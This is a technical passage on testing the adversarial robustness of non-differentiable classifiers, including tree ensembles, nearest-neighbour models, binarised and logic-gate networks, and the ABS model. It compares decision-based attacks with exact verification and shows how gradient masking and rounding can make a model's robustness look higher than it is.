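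Xue and Roshan explain that the attack needs probabilities, and that counts of eight votes aren't informative enough to guide it. If so, much of the apparent robustness comes from the coarse output, and an attack that uses only labels would be a better test. Their convolutional networks support this reading, because the 0-1 loss by itself gave them no protection on IMDB. Under attack, the accuracy of a 0-1 version fell from 84.9% to 0.2%, almost exactly like the smooth version, and only a change to how the network pools its features raised it to 67.9%.

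The same paper also reports that nobody has won a public challenge to break the group's CIFAR-10 models. This is evidence of robustness only if capable attackers tried, and the paper doesn't give the number of attempts. All the tests described here come from the group that designed the networks. A fairer assessment would require substitute-gradient attacks with several surrogates, and HopSkipJump or RayS run to convergence on a thousand images.

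### Does differentiability cause adversarial examples?

*Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an essay on adversarial examples and AI alignment, says that the differentiability that makes neural networks trainable is also "responsible for their downfall" against an attacker. Carlini's remark that anyone who can train a model can attack it rests on the same argument. If non-differentiable networks were harder to fool, that would support the essay's view.

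Differentiability makes adversarial examples easier to *find*. PGD can do in a hundred steps what may take a decision-based attack tens of thousands of queries. The stronger claim, that adversarial examples *exist* because models are differentiable, does not fit the evidence.

Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow found in *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) that adversarial examples transfer from other kinds of model to decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers, which have no gradient. These models already misclassified such inputs, and another model's gradient was enough for an attacker to find them. A random forest of eight decision trees was similarly vulnerable in the TextFooler experiment. Its accuracy on IMDB fell from 76.7% to 11%, while the 0-1 networks with one hidden layer kept 51%.

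Other non-differentiable models fail too. The linear 0-1 model and the sign-activation networks trained with the straight-through estimator lost nearly all their accuracy once the attacker used their weights. In the two-pixel example, adding a rounding step shortened the distance to an error. Adversarially trained networks, which are fully differentiable, are among the most robust models known.

The essay mentions that adversarial examples often carry over from one model to another, and discusses an explanation by Ilyas and colleagues that doesn't involve gradients. According to this explanation, images contain faint patterns that help predict the class but that a small change can reverse. A decision tree can learn to rely on these patterns just as a network can.

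Transfer attacks show that a tree has adversarial examples, but they don't measure how many it has compared with an equally accurate network. The 0-1 experiments leave open the possibility that some training methods produce decision boundaries with fewer adversarial examples. If so, it would make sense to investigate the training method rather than the missing gradient, since networks with the same sign activations gave very different results when trained differently.

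### Slow convergence and sensitive settings

These attacks can fail for reasons unrelated to the model's robustness, and a tester who counts a crash or a timeout as a failed attack will record the image as robust. The most common reason for failure is computing time. Attacking one image on the binarised network took Xue and colleagues three days on a processor core, so they stopped each attack after 100 iterations instead of the default 500. On the one image they checked, stopping early did not change the relative distances of the smooth and 0-1 networks. In *Robust binary classification with the 01 loss*, the code for both Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump crashed on the linear 0-1 models before finishing.

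Randomness in a model's answers is a problem for every attack that compares the answers to two queries. A single wrong label can send HopSkipJump's binary search into the wrong half of the line it is searching. *PopSkipJump* (2021) adapts the attack to models whose answers vary. Mahmood and colleagues left query-based attacks out of their study, citing evidence that even a little Gaussian noise on the input may stop them.

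Defences can also mask scores, just as rounding masks gradients. Djilani and colleagues describe one that alters a model's output scores to misdirect score-based attacks without reducing its accuracy. They also cite work in which preprocessing unknown to the attacker made attacks seven times less effective, until the researchers designed attacks that accounted for it. A tester who knows that the model rounds or resizes its input should therefore account for this when searching for adversarial inputs.

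Even on models without such obstacles, an attack that uses only labels tends to overestimate robustness. Many of the defended CIFAR-10 networks on the public RayS leaderboard have higher robust accuracy under RayS than under AutoAttack. The overestimate is visible because these networks have gradients, which allowed the stronger attack to be run. For a non-differentiable model, RayS may be the strongest attack anyone has run, so a similar overestimate could go unnoticed.

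## Exact tests for trees, nearest neighbours and logic circuits

For decision trees, nearest-neighbour classifiers and networks of logic gates, a tester can often measure how much an attack overestimates robustness. These models give the same answer throughout regions with simple shapes, or work on a limited number of bits, so a tester can calculate the distance to the nearest wrong answer, or prove that there is none within ε, without using gradients.

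### Why trees are constant on boxes

An image reaches a leaf of a decision tree only if it passes every test on the path to that leaf, and each test restricts one pixel to one side of a threshold. The images that reach a leaf therefore form a box, in which each pixel has limits that don't depend on the values of the other pixels.

Most tree models in practice are ensembles, which add up the outputs of many trees. An image reaches one leaf in each tree, and each leaf covers a box of possible images. Every image in the overlap of those boxes reaches the same leaves and so gets the same total score. The overlap is also a box, so clipping each pixel of any given image to the box's limits gives the closest point in it. The size of the smallest adversarial change is the distance from the original image to the nearest box with a wrong answer.

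Exact tests on tree ensembles are difficult because there can be so many boxes. A hundred trees with 16 leaves each allow up to 16¹⁰⁰ combinations of leaves, or about 10¹²⁰, although some are impossible because their boxes don't overlap. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, proved that even deciding whether an ensemble gives any input a positive score is NP-complete. Their proof turns each of m conditions, such as "x₁ is true, or x₂ is false, or x₃ is true", into a tree. The tree outputs +1 if its condition holds and −m if it fails, so the total is positive only if all m conditions hold at once. A fast method that worked on every ensemble would therefore also quickly decide whether any such list of conditions can be satisfied, and nobody knows a fast way to do that.

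### Three stumps by hand

The problem is much easier for stumps, which are trees with a single test. Suppose an ensemble has three stumps and outputs A when their total is positive:

| Stump | Test | Output if the test is true | Output if it is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x₁ ≥ 0.5 | +3 | −1 |
| 2 | x₁ < 0.7 | +3 | −1 |
| 3 | x₂ < 0.6 | +1 | −3 |

The image (0.6, 0.4) passes all three tests and scores 7, so the ensemble correctly outputs A. With an L-infinity limit of 0.15, the first pixel can be anywhere from 0.45 to 0.75. Stumps 1 and 2 together give 6 if it is at least 0.5 but below 0.7, and 2 otherwise. The second pixel can reach only 0.55, so stump 3 still gives 1. The lowest possible total is therefore 2 + 1 = 3, which proves that the image is robust at ε = 0.15.

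The worst total changes only when ε is large enough for a pixel to cross another threshold. This next happens at ε = 0.2, where the second pixel can reach 0.6 and stump 3 gives −3. The worst total is then 2 − 3 = −1, for example at (0.45, 0.6), so the smallest adversarial distance is exactly 0.2.

A finite-difference attack would miss this example even with h = ε = 0.2. Raising or lowering the first pixel by 0.2 reduces the total from 7 to 3, so the estimated slope for that pixel is zero. The attack therefore changes only the second pixel, which reduces the total to 3 and leaves the answer as A.

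*Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* (Andriushchenko and Hein, 2019) gives an exact test for any number of stumps. Each stump uses one pixel, and an L-infinity limit restricts the change to each pixel independently, so the tester can find the worst case for each pixel separately and add up the results. With T stumps, the time per image grows as T log T, and most of that time is spent sorting thresholds.

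The method was tested on telling the MNIST digits 2 and 6 apart at ε = 0.3. For an ensemble of 83 stumps, computing the exact result for all 1,990 test images took 48 milliseconds, compared with 14.5 seconds for a general-purpose solver. This ensemble, trained for robustness, had 97.0% clean accuracy and 90.8% robust accuracy, compared with 98.3% and 0.1% for ordinary stumps.

### The smallest change as a mixed-integer program

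In deeper trees, a leaf can depend on several pixels, so the tester can no longer treat pixels separately. Kantchelian and colleagues instead use a mixed-integer program, which combines linear constraints with yes/no variables, to search for the smallest change that causes an error. Tjeng and colleagues used the same kind of program for neural networks.

The three stumps are enough to show how this works. Let p₁ be 1 if x₁ < 0.5, p₂ be 1 if x₁ < 0.7 and p₃ be 1 if x₂ < 0.6, and let each be 0 otherwise. The total score is then −1 − 4p₁ + 4p₂ + 4p₃, and the program is to minimise b subject to:

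- p₁ ≤ p₂, because a pixel below 0.5 is also below 0.7
- −1 − 4p₁ + 4p₂ + 4p₃ ≤ 0, so that the answer is wrong
- 0.1p₁ ≤ b, 0.1(1 − p₂) ≤ b and 0.2(1 − p₃) ≤ b, so that b is at least the change to each pixel.

The solution is b = 0.2, as before. Without the first constraint, the solver could choose p₁ = 1, p₂ = 0 and p₃ = 1, which gives a total of −1 and b = 0.1. But no pixel can be both below 0.5 and at least 0.7.

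For deeper trees, the program also has a variable for each leaf. Exactly one leaf variable in each tree must equal 1, and a leaf's variable can equal 1 only if the image satisfies every condition on the path to that leaf. The program grows in proportion to the size of the ensemble, but the time to solve it can grow much faster. If the solver stops early, the best solution so far gives an upper bound on the smallest adversarial distance, and the solver's bound gives a lower one. A tester should report such images as undecided unless one of the bounds shows whether an adversarial image exists within the chosen ε.

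Kantchelian and colleagues used the method on 100 images of the digits 2 and 6. Their boosted ensemble had 1,000 trees of depth 4, their random forest had 80 deeper trees, and both misclassified at most 0.25% of test images. Yet they were the easiest to fool of the seven standard models compared, whether the researchers measured changes to an image by L0, L1 (the sum of the changes to all pixels), L2 or L-infinity.

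The neural network's distances in this comparison came from a gradient attack, so they may be too large. But the trees also did worse than an equally accurate model made of 60 linear pieces, whose distances were exact. On this task at least, the trees, which have no gradient, had closer adversarial examples than the models that have one.

Kantchelian and colleagues then trained another boosted ensemble on more than 11 million adversarial examples limited in L0. It became the most robust of all the models in L0 but was less robust than the original ensemble in the other three norms. It had 1,000 trees of depth 6 and was much harder to test. The solver was still running after a day on a six-core processor.

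### How much attacks overestimate

When an exact search is too slow, a tester can still use the boxes to guide an attack. Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh (2020), in *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles*, start from an image that the ensemble gets wrong and list the leaf it reaches in each tree. Their attack works as follows:

1. Find the point in the current box that is closest to the original image.
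2. Find the trees whose leaf boxes stop this point from moving closer.
3. For each of those trees, try every other leaf whose box overlaps the boxes of all the remaining trees.
4. Move to the resulting box that is closest to the original image and still gives a wrong answer, and repeat until none is closer.

A decision-based attack such as HopSkipJump moves through the image space in small steps, but a tree ensemble's boundary is full of corners. The path to a closer adversarial example may first lead away from the original image, in which case the attack stops too soon. An attack can get past a corner by moving the image directly into a different leaf. Changing one pixel at a time works less well, because reaching a new leaf often requires changing several pixels at once. In L2 tests on MNIST, Zhang and colleagues found adversarial examples at an average distance of 0.108 from the original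 image by changing leaves and 0.229 by changing single pixels.

On an ordinary boosted ensemble for MNIST, with 200 trees for each of the ten digits, they compared several attacks with the exact solver under L-infinity:

| Method | Distance found, relative to the exact minimum | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|
| Exact solver | 1 | 375 |
| Leaf-based attack | 2.07 | 0.237 |
| Cube attack | 4 | 4.42 |
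| HopSkipJump | 8.36 | 1.8 |
| Sign-OPT | 13.93 | 3.7 |

If the smallest adversarial change to an image were 0.05, HopSkipJump would typically find one of about 0.42, and the image would wrongly count as robust at ε = 0.3. Even the leaf-based attack overestimated the smallest change by a factor of two. The ratios may be smaller for other ensembles, but these results are a reason for caution when a non-differentiable model's robustness claim depends only on decision-based attacks.

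The cube attack in the table comes from Andriushchenko and Hein. Like Square Attack, it is a random search that uses output scores. At each step it picks about half of the pixels at random, pushes each one to the top or bottom of its permitted range, and keeps the result if the margin of the correct class falls. They ran it on many small ensembles for which they also had exact results, so the attack gap is known:

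| Task | Boosted trees | Robust accuracy under the cube attack | Exact robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 1 and 5, ε = 0.3 | Depth 4, ordinary training | 40.9% | 9.3% |
| Digits 1 and 5, ε = 0.3 | Depth 4, provable training | 98.7% | 98.7% |
| Two traffic signs, ε = 8/255 | Depth 8, adversarial training | 93.9% | 86.7% |
| Two traffic signs, ε = 8/255 | Depth 8, provable training | 89.5% | 89.4% |

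"Provable training" here means choosing the trees to improve a robustness guarantee. The attack's result is almost exact for the two ensembles trained this way but is off by more than 31 points for the ordinary trees.

The attack also gets the ranking wrong on the traffic signs. Adversarial training appears better by 4.4 points under the attack, but it is 2.7 points worse in the exact results. The adversarially trained ensemble learned from examples made by the cube attack, so it may resist that attack especially well. This result is a reason to keep using a solver when two models are close, although Andriushchenko and Hein suggest that the attack's close agreement with exact results on many models could make computationally demanding solvers unnecessary.

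### Certified results for trees

A faster way to prove robustness is to find the worst leaf that a permitted change can reach in each tree separately, then add up the outputs of these leaves. If the total still gives the correct class, no permitted change can cause an error. For the three stumps at ε = 0.15, the total is −1 − 1 + 1 = −1, so the method fails to certify the image. The image is actually safe, because the true worst total is 3. Stumps 1 and 2 reach their worst outputs at opposite ends of the first pixel's range, so no single change can produce both.

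Andriushchenko and Hein train their trees to make this bound as good as possible. For every candidate threshold, they assume an attacker can send each training image within ε of the threshold to the worse side. They then choose the threshold and outputs that minimise the resulting loss. When the task is telling 2s from 6s, ordinary trees mostly split close to 0 or 1, where a tiny change can flip the test, while trees trained this way almost always split between 0.3 and 0.7.

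The table compares these trees with convolutional networks from several research groups, labelled by first author. In each range, the first figure is the certified lower bound and the second is the upper bound from an attack. The two bounds are equal for the trees, so their robust accuracy is known exactly.

| Data | Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | Network, Wong | 86.5% | 73.1–73.8% |
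| | Network, Xiao | 97.3% | 80.7–92.1% |
| | Trees | 97.3% | 87.5% |
| | Network, Gowal | 98.3% | 92.0–93.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing), ε = 0.1 | Network, Wong | 78.3% | 65.5–68.4% |
| | Network, Croce | 85.5% | 69.3–73.4% |
| | Trees | 85.9% | 76.8% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | Network, Xiao | 40.5% | 20.3–26.8% |
| | Network, Wong | 28.7% | at least 21.8% |
| | Trees | 41.5% | 25.3% |
| | Network, Dvijotham | 40.6% | 29.2–32.3% |
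| | Network, Gowal | 49.5% | 32.0–34.8% |

The trees are more robust than both networks on Fashion-MNIST and less robust than Gowal's on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Andriushchenko and Hein also rank the trees above Xiao's networks, which is correct for guaranteed accuracy. But the true robust accuracy of Xiao's MNIST network could be anywhere from 80.7% to 92.1%, so it may be more robust than the trees. Xiao's CIFAR-10 network may be too. Attacks have reduced the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network to 88.00%, but its true robust accuracy may be above or below the trees' 87.5%.

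The exact result on MNIST took 5.5 days for an ensemble with 37 trees per class, or about 48 seconds per image. The solver only had to decide whether an error existed within ε; finding the smallest change takes about a hundred times longer on average. The tree-by-tree bound took 4.6 seconds for the whole test set and certified 84.2% of the images. On Fashion-MNIST, the two methods took 3.3 days and 4.2 seconds, and the bound certified 74.1%. A tester with a larger ensemble can therefore report the fast bound together with the result of an attack. The bound is much less useful for trees with ordinary training. On the digits 2 and 6, it certified none of the images for an ordinary ensemble whose exact robust accuracy was 10.4%.

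These guarantees cover only the stated kind of change. The trees' decisions depend on individual pixels, and Andriushchenko and Hein warn that shifting the traffic-sign images by several pixels would ruin the trees' accuracy.

### The boundary between two training points

A nearest-neighbour classifier that uses only the closest training point divides the input space into Voronoi cells, each made up of the inputs closest to one training point. These cells are convex, like boxes, but their sides can face in any direction.

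Let x be an image, a its nearest training point, which has the correct label, and b a training point with a different label. The boundary between a and b consists of the points equally far from both. To find how far away it is, write down how much closer x + δ is to a than to b, in squared L2 distances:

‖x + δ − b‖² − ‖x + δ − a‖² = ‖x − b‖² − ‖x − a‖² − 2δ·(b − a)

The squared terms in δ cancel, so the boundary is flat. To reach it, the attacker must make 2δ·(b − a) equal to ‖x − b‖² − ‖x − a‖². The most efficient L2 change points along b − a, so the distance is

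(‖x − b‖² − ‖x − a‖²) / (2‖b − a‖₂)

Under L-infinity, the best change moves every pixel by the same amount in the direction of sign(b − a), just as FGSM uses the sign of the gradient. The sum of the absolute values of the entries of b − a then replaces ‖b − a‖₂ in the formula.

For example, let x = (0.6, 0.4), a = (0.7, 0.3) with label A and b = (0.3, 0.6) with label B. The squared distances from x are 0.02 to a and 0.13 to b. The difference b − a is (−0.4, 0.3), which has length 0.5, so the L2 distance to the boundary is 0.11/1 = 0.11. The L-infinity distance is 0.11/1.4, or about 0.079.

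With more training points, crossing one boundary may not be enough to change the answer. If we add a third point c = (0.45, 0.5) with label A, the attacker still crosses the boundary between a and b at (0.512, 0.466), but that position is much closer to c than to b, so the answer is still A. The boundary between c and b is 0.27 away in L2, and its nearest point, (0.375, 0.55), is already closer to b than to a. The smallest adversarial distance is therefore 0.27, more than twice the distance to the first boundary.

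### Searching the cells

To find the smallest change in general, the tester takes each wrongly labelled training point b in turn and looks for the smallest δ for which x + δ is at least as close to b as to *every* correctly labelled point a:

2δ·(b − a) ≥ ‖x − b‖² − ‖x − a‖² for every a with the correct label

Other wrongly labelled points don't need constraints, because the answer is still wrong if one of them is closer than b. The constraints are all linear, so the problem is a quadratic program under L2 and a linear program under L-infinity. Solvers can find the exact minimum of either without the branching that trees require. The smallest result over all choices of b is the exact adversarial distance.

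The amount of computation depends on the number of training points. MNIST has 60,000 training images, about 6,000 for each digit, so a full search for one test image would require solving about 54,000 programs, each with about 6,000 constraints. The tester can skip many of these programs by using lower bounds. To get closer to b than to all the correctly labelled points, the attacker must cross the boundary between b and each of those points, so the distance to the farthest of these boundaries is a lower bound for b. If it exceeds the smallest adversarial distance found so far, the tester can leave b out. The smallest of these lower bounds over all b also gives a quick proof of robustness when it is greater than ε.

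A classifier that takes a vote among the k nearest points is much harder to test. Its answer depends on which set of k points is nearest, and the number of possible sets grows very fast, reaching about 3.6 × 10¹³ for k = 3 and 60,000 training images. A tester can search only the sets near the image, but this gives only an upper bound on the distance. Yang and colleagues (2019) use a similar shortcut in an attack on tree ensembles, which Zhang and colleagues describe as searching only the regions that contain training examples.

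### Turning a binarised network into a formula

In a binarised neural network, the weights and the outputs of hidden units are all −1 or +1. Writing −1 as 0 and +1 as 1 makes each layer a Boolean function, a rule that turns one list of bits into another. *An Automata-Theoretic Approach to Synthesizing Binarized Neural Networks* (Tao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes the whole network as a chain of such functions.

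Take a unit with weights (+1, +1, −1) that outputs +1 when its weighted sum is positive. In Boolean terms, it outputs 1 when at least two of these statements hold: x₁ is 1, x₂ is 1, x₃ is 0. As a formula, this is

(x₁ AND x₂) OR (x₁ AND NOT x₃) OR (x₂ AND NOT x₃)

For a unit with 784 inputs, a formula listing every possible majority would be too long to write out, so the tester adds variables to count how many statements hold.

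The tester then joins three formulas: one for the network, one that limits the input to permitted changes, and one that requires a wrong answer. A SAT solver, a program that finds values that make a Boolean formula true, searches for an input that satisfies all three. Any such input is an adversarial example, and if the solver proves that none exists, the image is robust to the permitted changes.

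When the input consists of bits, Tao and colleagues define ε as the number of bits that may change, which is an L0 limit. If the model instead rounds a greyscale image at 0.5, an L-infinity limit of ε lets only the pixels within ε of 0.5 flip, and the other bits stay fixed. If only 20 pixels can flip, there are 2²⁰ (about a million) possible rounded images, and the tester can run the model on all of them to get an exact answer without a solver. This works for any deterministic model that rounds its inputs.

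Some researchers use binary decision diagrams instead of SAT solvers. A binary decision diagram is a decision tree over the bits, made compact by storing identical branches only once. After building one for the permitted inputs, testers can also use it to count the adversarial examples. Other researchers choose network designs that a SAT solver can handle more easily.

Tao and colleagues also cite a proof that verification is PSPACE-hard for networks that use low-precision numbers, when the property is written in terms of bits. This means the problem is at least as hard as any NP problem and probably harder. Other work they cite found that rounding a network can destroy its robustness, so a proof for the full-precision network doesn't guarantee that the rounded one is robust. The tester has to verify the version people will use.

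### Logic gate networks

In a logic gate network, each gate takes two input bits and applies one of the 16 possible rules for combining them, such as AND, OR or XOR (true when exactly one input is true). The connections are chosen at random and stay fixed. Each class has its own group of output gates, and the network predicts the class whose group contains the most ones.

Training uses smooth versions of the gates (Brändle, Aczel and colleagues, 2025, *From MNIST to ImageNet*). For inputs a and b between 0 and 1, AND becomes ab, OR becomes a + b − ab, and XOR becomes a + b − 2ab. Each unit starts as a weighted mixture of all 16 two-input gates, and gradient descent adjusts the weights. After training, each unit keeps only the gate with the largest weight, and the finished network has no usable gradient.

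These networks are easier to turn into formulas than binarised ones because no hidden unit has to count. If c is the output of an AND gate, three clauses describe it completely:

(a OR NOT c) AND (b OR NOT c) AND (c OR NOT a OR NOT b)

No gate needs more than four clauses, one for each combination of inputs. Counting is necessary only at the end, to compare the classes.

In *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification*, Kresse, Yu and colleagues (2025) verified networks with three layers of 50 to 300 gates. They used five datasets of personal records rather than images, including census data for predicting income and records of loan applicants. To count the ones in each class, they added a sorting network, a fixed circuit that moves all the ones to the front. The kth bit is then 1 exactly when there are at least k ones.

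Kresse and colleagues checked global robustness, which covers all possible inputs instead of one test example at a time. If the network classifies an input with confidence above κ, every similar input must get the same label. Confidence is the winning class's share of all the ones in the output, and two inputs are similar if no numerical feature differs by more than ε steps on a scale of at most 20. The formula contains two copies of the network, one for each input. They then searched for the lowest κ at which the solver could prove the property.

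They ran the same search for fairness, where the two inputs differ only in a sensitive attribute such as ethnicity. With a limit of eight hours, the search finished for every network on four of the datasets, including networks with more than 100 gates per layer. On the loan data, which has the most features, it ran out of time for most networks of that size. For one of the largest networks trained on criminal-justice records, with 300 gates per layer, each query took less than ten seconds.

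These results don't give a robust accuracy comparable to the figures for trees. The guarantee covers only inputs classified with confidence of at least κ, and may cover none. On the census data with two income classes, no possible input reached κ when ε was four or five steps. Kresse and colleagues checked for this, unlike an earlier study of ordinary networks.

Their networks were also very small. The largest had 900 gates, while the standard image network of Brändle and colleagues has six layers of 64,000, or 384,000 in total. The CIFAR-10 network in Yousefi, Plesner and colleagues (2025), *Mind the Gap*, has 12 layers of about 256,000 gates, or roughly 3 million in total. How long a solver takes depends on where the gates are as well as how many there are. In one test by Kresse and colleagues, enlarging the earlier layers increased the time only slightly, while enlarging the output layer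 increased it substantially. This is a problem for image networks, which have thousands of output gates per class.

Each output gate of a six-layer network depends on at most 2⁶ = 64 input bits, so a single output is fairly easy to analyse. But the predicted class depends on thousands of outputs that share inputs, and a solver has to analyse them together. Kresse and colleagues leave complex image tasks for future work.

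For a network too large to verify, the smooth version used in training is a natural source of substitute gradients. But Yousefi and colleagues report that replacing its mixtures with single gates can lower accuracy by 3%. Their training method reduces this gap by 98%. It adds random noise to the choice of gate, and it uses a single gate in the forward pass and the smooth mixture only in the backward pass, as in BPDA. An attacker could reuse that backward pass against the finished network, together with a substitute for the step that turns pixels into bits.

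## Why MNIST results are easy to misread

Researchers often test non-differentiable models on MNIST, where, unusually, nearly all pixels are black (0) or white (1), with some grey ones along the edges of the strokes. Rounding the pixels therefore gives a model real protection. But rounding also removes the gradient, so a gradient attack can fail for that reason alone and produce the same high score as real protection.

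### What rounding protects against

Suppose a model turns every pixel below 0.5 into 0 and every other pixel into 1. Under an L-infinity limit of 0.3, an attacker can raise a black pixel from 0 to 0.3, which still rounds to 0, and lower a white pixel from 1 to 0.7, which still rounds to 1. Only pixels with original values between 0.2 and 0.8 can flip. If an image has 650 black pixels, 100 white ones and 34 in that grey range, the attacker can flip only 34 of the 784 pixels.

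At ε = 0.5, an attacker can raise every black pixel to 0.5, which rounds to white. The attacker can therefore make the rounded image of any digit entirely white, so no classifier can identify the digit from it.

An L2 limit works differently, because the attacker can concentrate the whole change on a few pixels. With rounding, turning a black pixel white takes a change of 0.5, which uses 0.5² = 0.25 of the squared limit. For ε = 1.5 the squared limit is 2.25, enough to flip nine pixels. Without rounding, turning a black pixel fully white takes a change of 1, so the same limit allows only two. Rounding therefore helps an L2 attacker who wants to change a few pixels completely. An L0 limit of 12 lets the attacker turn 12 black pixels white with or without rounding.

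Schott and colleagues compared an ordinary convolutional network with one of the same design that was trained and tested on images with each pixel rounded to 0 or 1. Under L-infinity changes of up to 0.3, the strongest attacks reduced accuracy to 0% for the ordinary network and 64% for the rounding network. Under L2 changes of up to 1.5, they reduced it to 8% and 3%, respectively.

PGD with the model's own gradient would not show whether rounding protects the model. If it starts from the original image, it leaves the image unchanged under both norms, so the measured accuracy is the network's clean accuracy of 98.5%. That figure is at least 34 points too high under L-infinity and at least 95 points too high under L2.

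Rounding should protect much less on colour photographs. Their pixels take values all along the scale, so many are close to any threshold the designer chooses.

### A classifier that reconstructs the image

Schott and colleagues designed a model called analysis by synthesis (ABS) to be robust in several norms at once. An ordinary network turns an image directly into ten scores, one per digit. For each digit from 0 to 9, ABS instead generates the closest match it can to the image, then picks the digit whose match fits best.

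Each digit c has a generator G_c, a network that turns a list of eight numbers, z, into a picture of that digit. The generator is half of a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks that learn to compress images and reproduce them. To classify an image x, ABS goes through these steps for every digit:

1. Try 8,000 random lists z and keep the one that fits x best.
2. Improve this z with 50 steps of gradient descent.
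3. Compute the digit's score from the best z.

The score is

score_c(x) = max over z of [ −‖G_c(z) − x‖₂² / (2σ²) − penalty(z) ]

Here σ is a constant that sets how much reconstruction errors count, and the penalty grows as z moves away from typical values. A variant, Binary ABS, has the same weights but rounds each pixel to 0 or 1, with a threshold of 0.5, before the search. It also multiplies each digit's score by a factor between 0.96 and 1.06, which improves its clean accuracy.

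This design allows a robustness estimate that needs no attack. If an attacker changes x by ε in L2, the distance from x to any fixed picture changes by at most ε. Let d_y be the distance from x to the best picture of the correct digit, and d_c the distance to the best picture of any other digit. At worst, the attacker increases the first to d_y + ε and reduces the second to d_c − ε. Leaving out the penalty, the answer can't change as long as

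ε < (d_c − d_y) / 2

If d_y is 3 and d_c is 5, every change smaller than 1 is safe. With the penalty included, Schott and colleagues calculated an average safe distance of 0.690 for ABS on the MNIST test set. This isn't quite a proof, because it assumes that the search finds the best z for every digit. It also leaves a wide range for the size of the smallest change that would fool the model, since the smallest changes their attacks found had a median of 2.3.

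### How Schott and colleagues attacked it

Because ABS runs an optimisation loop for every prediction, Schott and colleagues conceded that its missing gradients "might give the model an unfair advantage". To compensate, they ran a wide range of other attacks:

- gradient attacks with gradients estimated by finite differences, repeated with several probe sizes
- transfer attacks computed on a substitute network
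- Boundary Attack
- the Pointwise Attack, a new label-only attack for L0, which adds black and white specks until the model makes an error and then restores as many pixels as it can
- the Latent Descent attack, which they designed for ABS.

Latent Descent finds the wrong digit with the highest score and moves the image 1% of the way towards the picture that the model generated for that digit. It repeats this until the model's answer changes, then uses binary search to make the change to the image smaller.

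For models that round their input, Schott and colleagues also reduced the size of each adversarial change after the attack. They set every changed pixel either back to its original value or to exactly 0.5, whichever left the rounded image the same. Without this step, the measured robustness of these models would have been too high.

They counted an image as robust only if every attack failed on it. The table gives the accuracy that remained, including results for the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues and for a nearest-neighbour classifier:

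| Model | Clean | L-infinity, ε = 0.3 | L2, ε = 1.5 | L0, ε = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 99.1% | 0% | 8% | 19% |
| CNN with rounding | 98.5% | 64% | 3% | 38% |
| Nearest neighbour | 96.9% | 22% | 53% | 34% |
| Adversarially trained network | 98.8% | 88% | 35% | 0% |
| Binary ABS | 99.0% | 77% | 39% | 82% |
| ABS | 99.0% | 8% | 80% | 78% |

The adversarially trained network is best under L-infinity, ABS under L2 and Binary ABS under L0. The two versions of ABS share their weights, so comparing them gives the clearest evidence about rounding. Rounding raises accuracy under L-infinity from 8% to 77% but lowers it under L2 from 80% to 39%. A paper that reported only one of these norms could present rounding as a strong defence or a serious mistake.

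### The best attack differs from model to model

The L2 results for individual attacks show how inaccurate a robustness estimate from a single attack can be. DeepFool, which appears twice in the table, repeatedly treats the model as linear and moves the input to the nearest estimated boundary. The gradient attacks on the CNN with rounding use the straight-through estimator.

| Attack, L2, ε = 1.5 | CNN with rounding | Adversarially trained network | Binary ABS | ABS |
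|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 84% | 37% | 91% | 83% |
| Transfer attacks | 38% | 94% | 86% | 94% |
| PGD | 11% | 88% | not run | not run |
| PGD, estimated gradients | 50% | 88% | 63% | 87% |
| DeepFool | 11% | 91% | not run | not run |
| DeepFool, estimated gradients | 5% | 90% | 41% | 83% |
| Latent Descent | not run | not run | 97% | 85% |
| All attacks, including others | 3% | 35% | 39% | 80% |

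The common rule of using gradient attacks on differentiable models and label-only attacks on the rest would overstate the robustness of both networks here. The CNN with rounding keeps 84% accuracy under Boundary Attack, a label-only attack, but 11% under an attack using the straight-through gradient. The adversarially trained network is fully differentiable, but it keeps 88% or more under every gradient attack and 37% under Boundary Attack.

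If a tester had run only Boundary Attack on these two networks, the one with rounding would have appeared more than twice as robust as the other. With all attacks combined, the network with rounding has 3% accuracy and the other has 35%.

With estimated gradients, PGD left the CNN with rounding at 50% accuracy, while DeepFool, using the same kind of estimates, reduced it to 5%. PGD's median distance was infinite, meaning it failed at any distance on at least half of the images, which is a clear sign of a fault in the attack. DeepFool was the strongest single attack on this network, so one bad result isn't enough reason to give up on estimated gradients.

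Mądry and colleagues tested their network in L2 with PGD and reported that it kept good accuracy even at ε = 4.5. Schott and colleagues read a median distance of more than 5 from their plot of the results, but the median under Boundary Attack was only 1.4. The ordinary CNN's median was 1.1, so training against L-infinity changes added very little robustness in L2.

### How much the missing gradient may have helped ABS

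ABS may be less protected by its missing gradient than the admission about an "unfair advantage" suggests. Mądry and colleagues justify adversarial training with Danskin's theorem, which concerns functions defined as a maximum. Under certain smoothness conditions, the slope of such a function is the slope at the best point, with that point held fixed. Each ABS score is a maximum over z, so if z* is the best list for digit c, then

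∇ₓ score_c(x) = (G_c(z*) − x) / σ²

An attacker can compute this from the picture the model has already generated, without backpropagating through the search. To raise the score of a wrong digit c relative to the correct digit y, the attacker moves the image in the direction G_c − G_y, the difference between the pictures generated for the two digits.

Latent Descent moves in the direction G_c − x. If the model reproduces the correct digit well, G_y is almost the same as x, so this direction nearly matches the gradient's. Latent Descent is therefore close to a gradient attack on ABS, and it left the model with 85% accuracy, about as low as the best single attacks did. This makes it less likely, though not impossible, that a better use of the gradient would lower the 80% sharply.

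Latent Descent was less effective against Binary ABS than plain Gaussian noise, leaving it at 97% accuracy compared with 89%. The attack makes small changes to many pixels, and most of these changes are probably too small to push a pixel across the rounding threshold. Nearly all of the drop to 39% came from DeepFool with estimated gradients. The table has no straight-through results for Binary ABS, although combining that estimator with the gradient above would be simple, so the true L2 accuracy could be well below 39%.

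The absence of gradient attacks may matter less under L-infinity. On the CNN with rounding, DeepFool left 74% accuracy with straight-through gradients and 67% with estimated gradients, while PGD left 70% with either. For Binary ABS, a tester could also search directly over the grey pixels that can flip at ε = 0.3, and try every combination on images with only a few such pixels.

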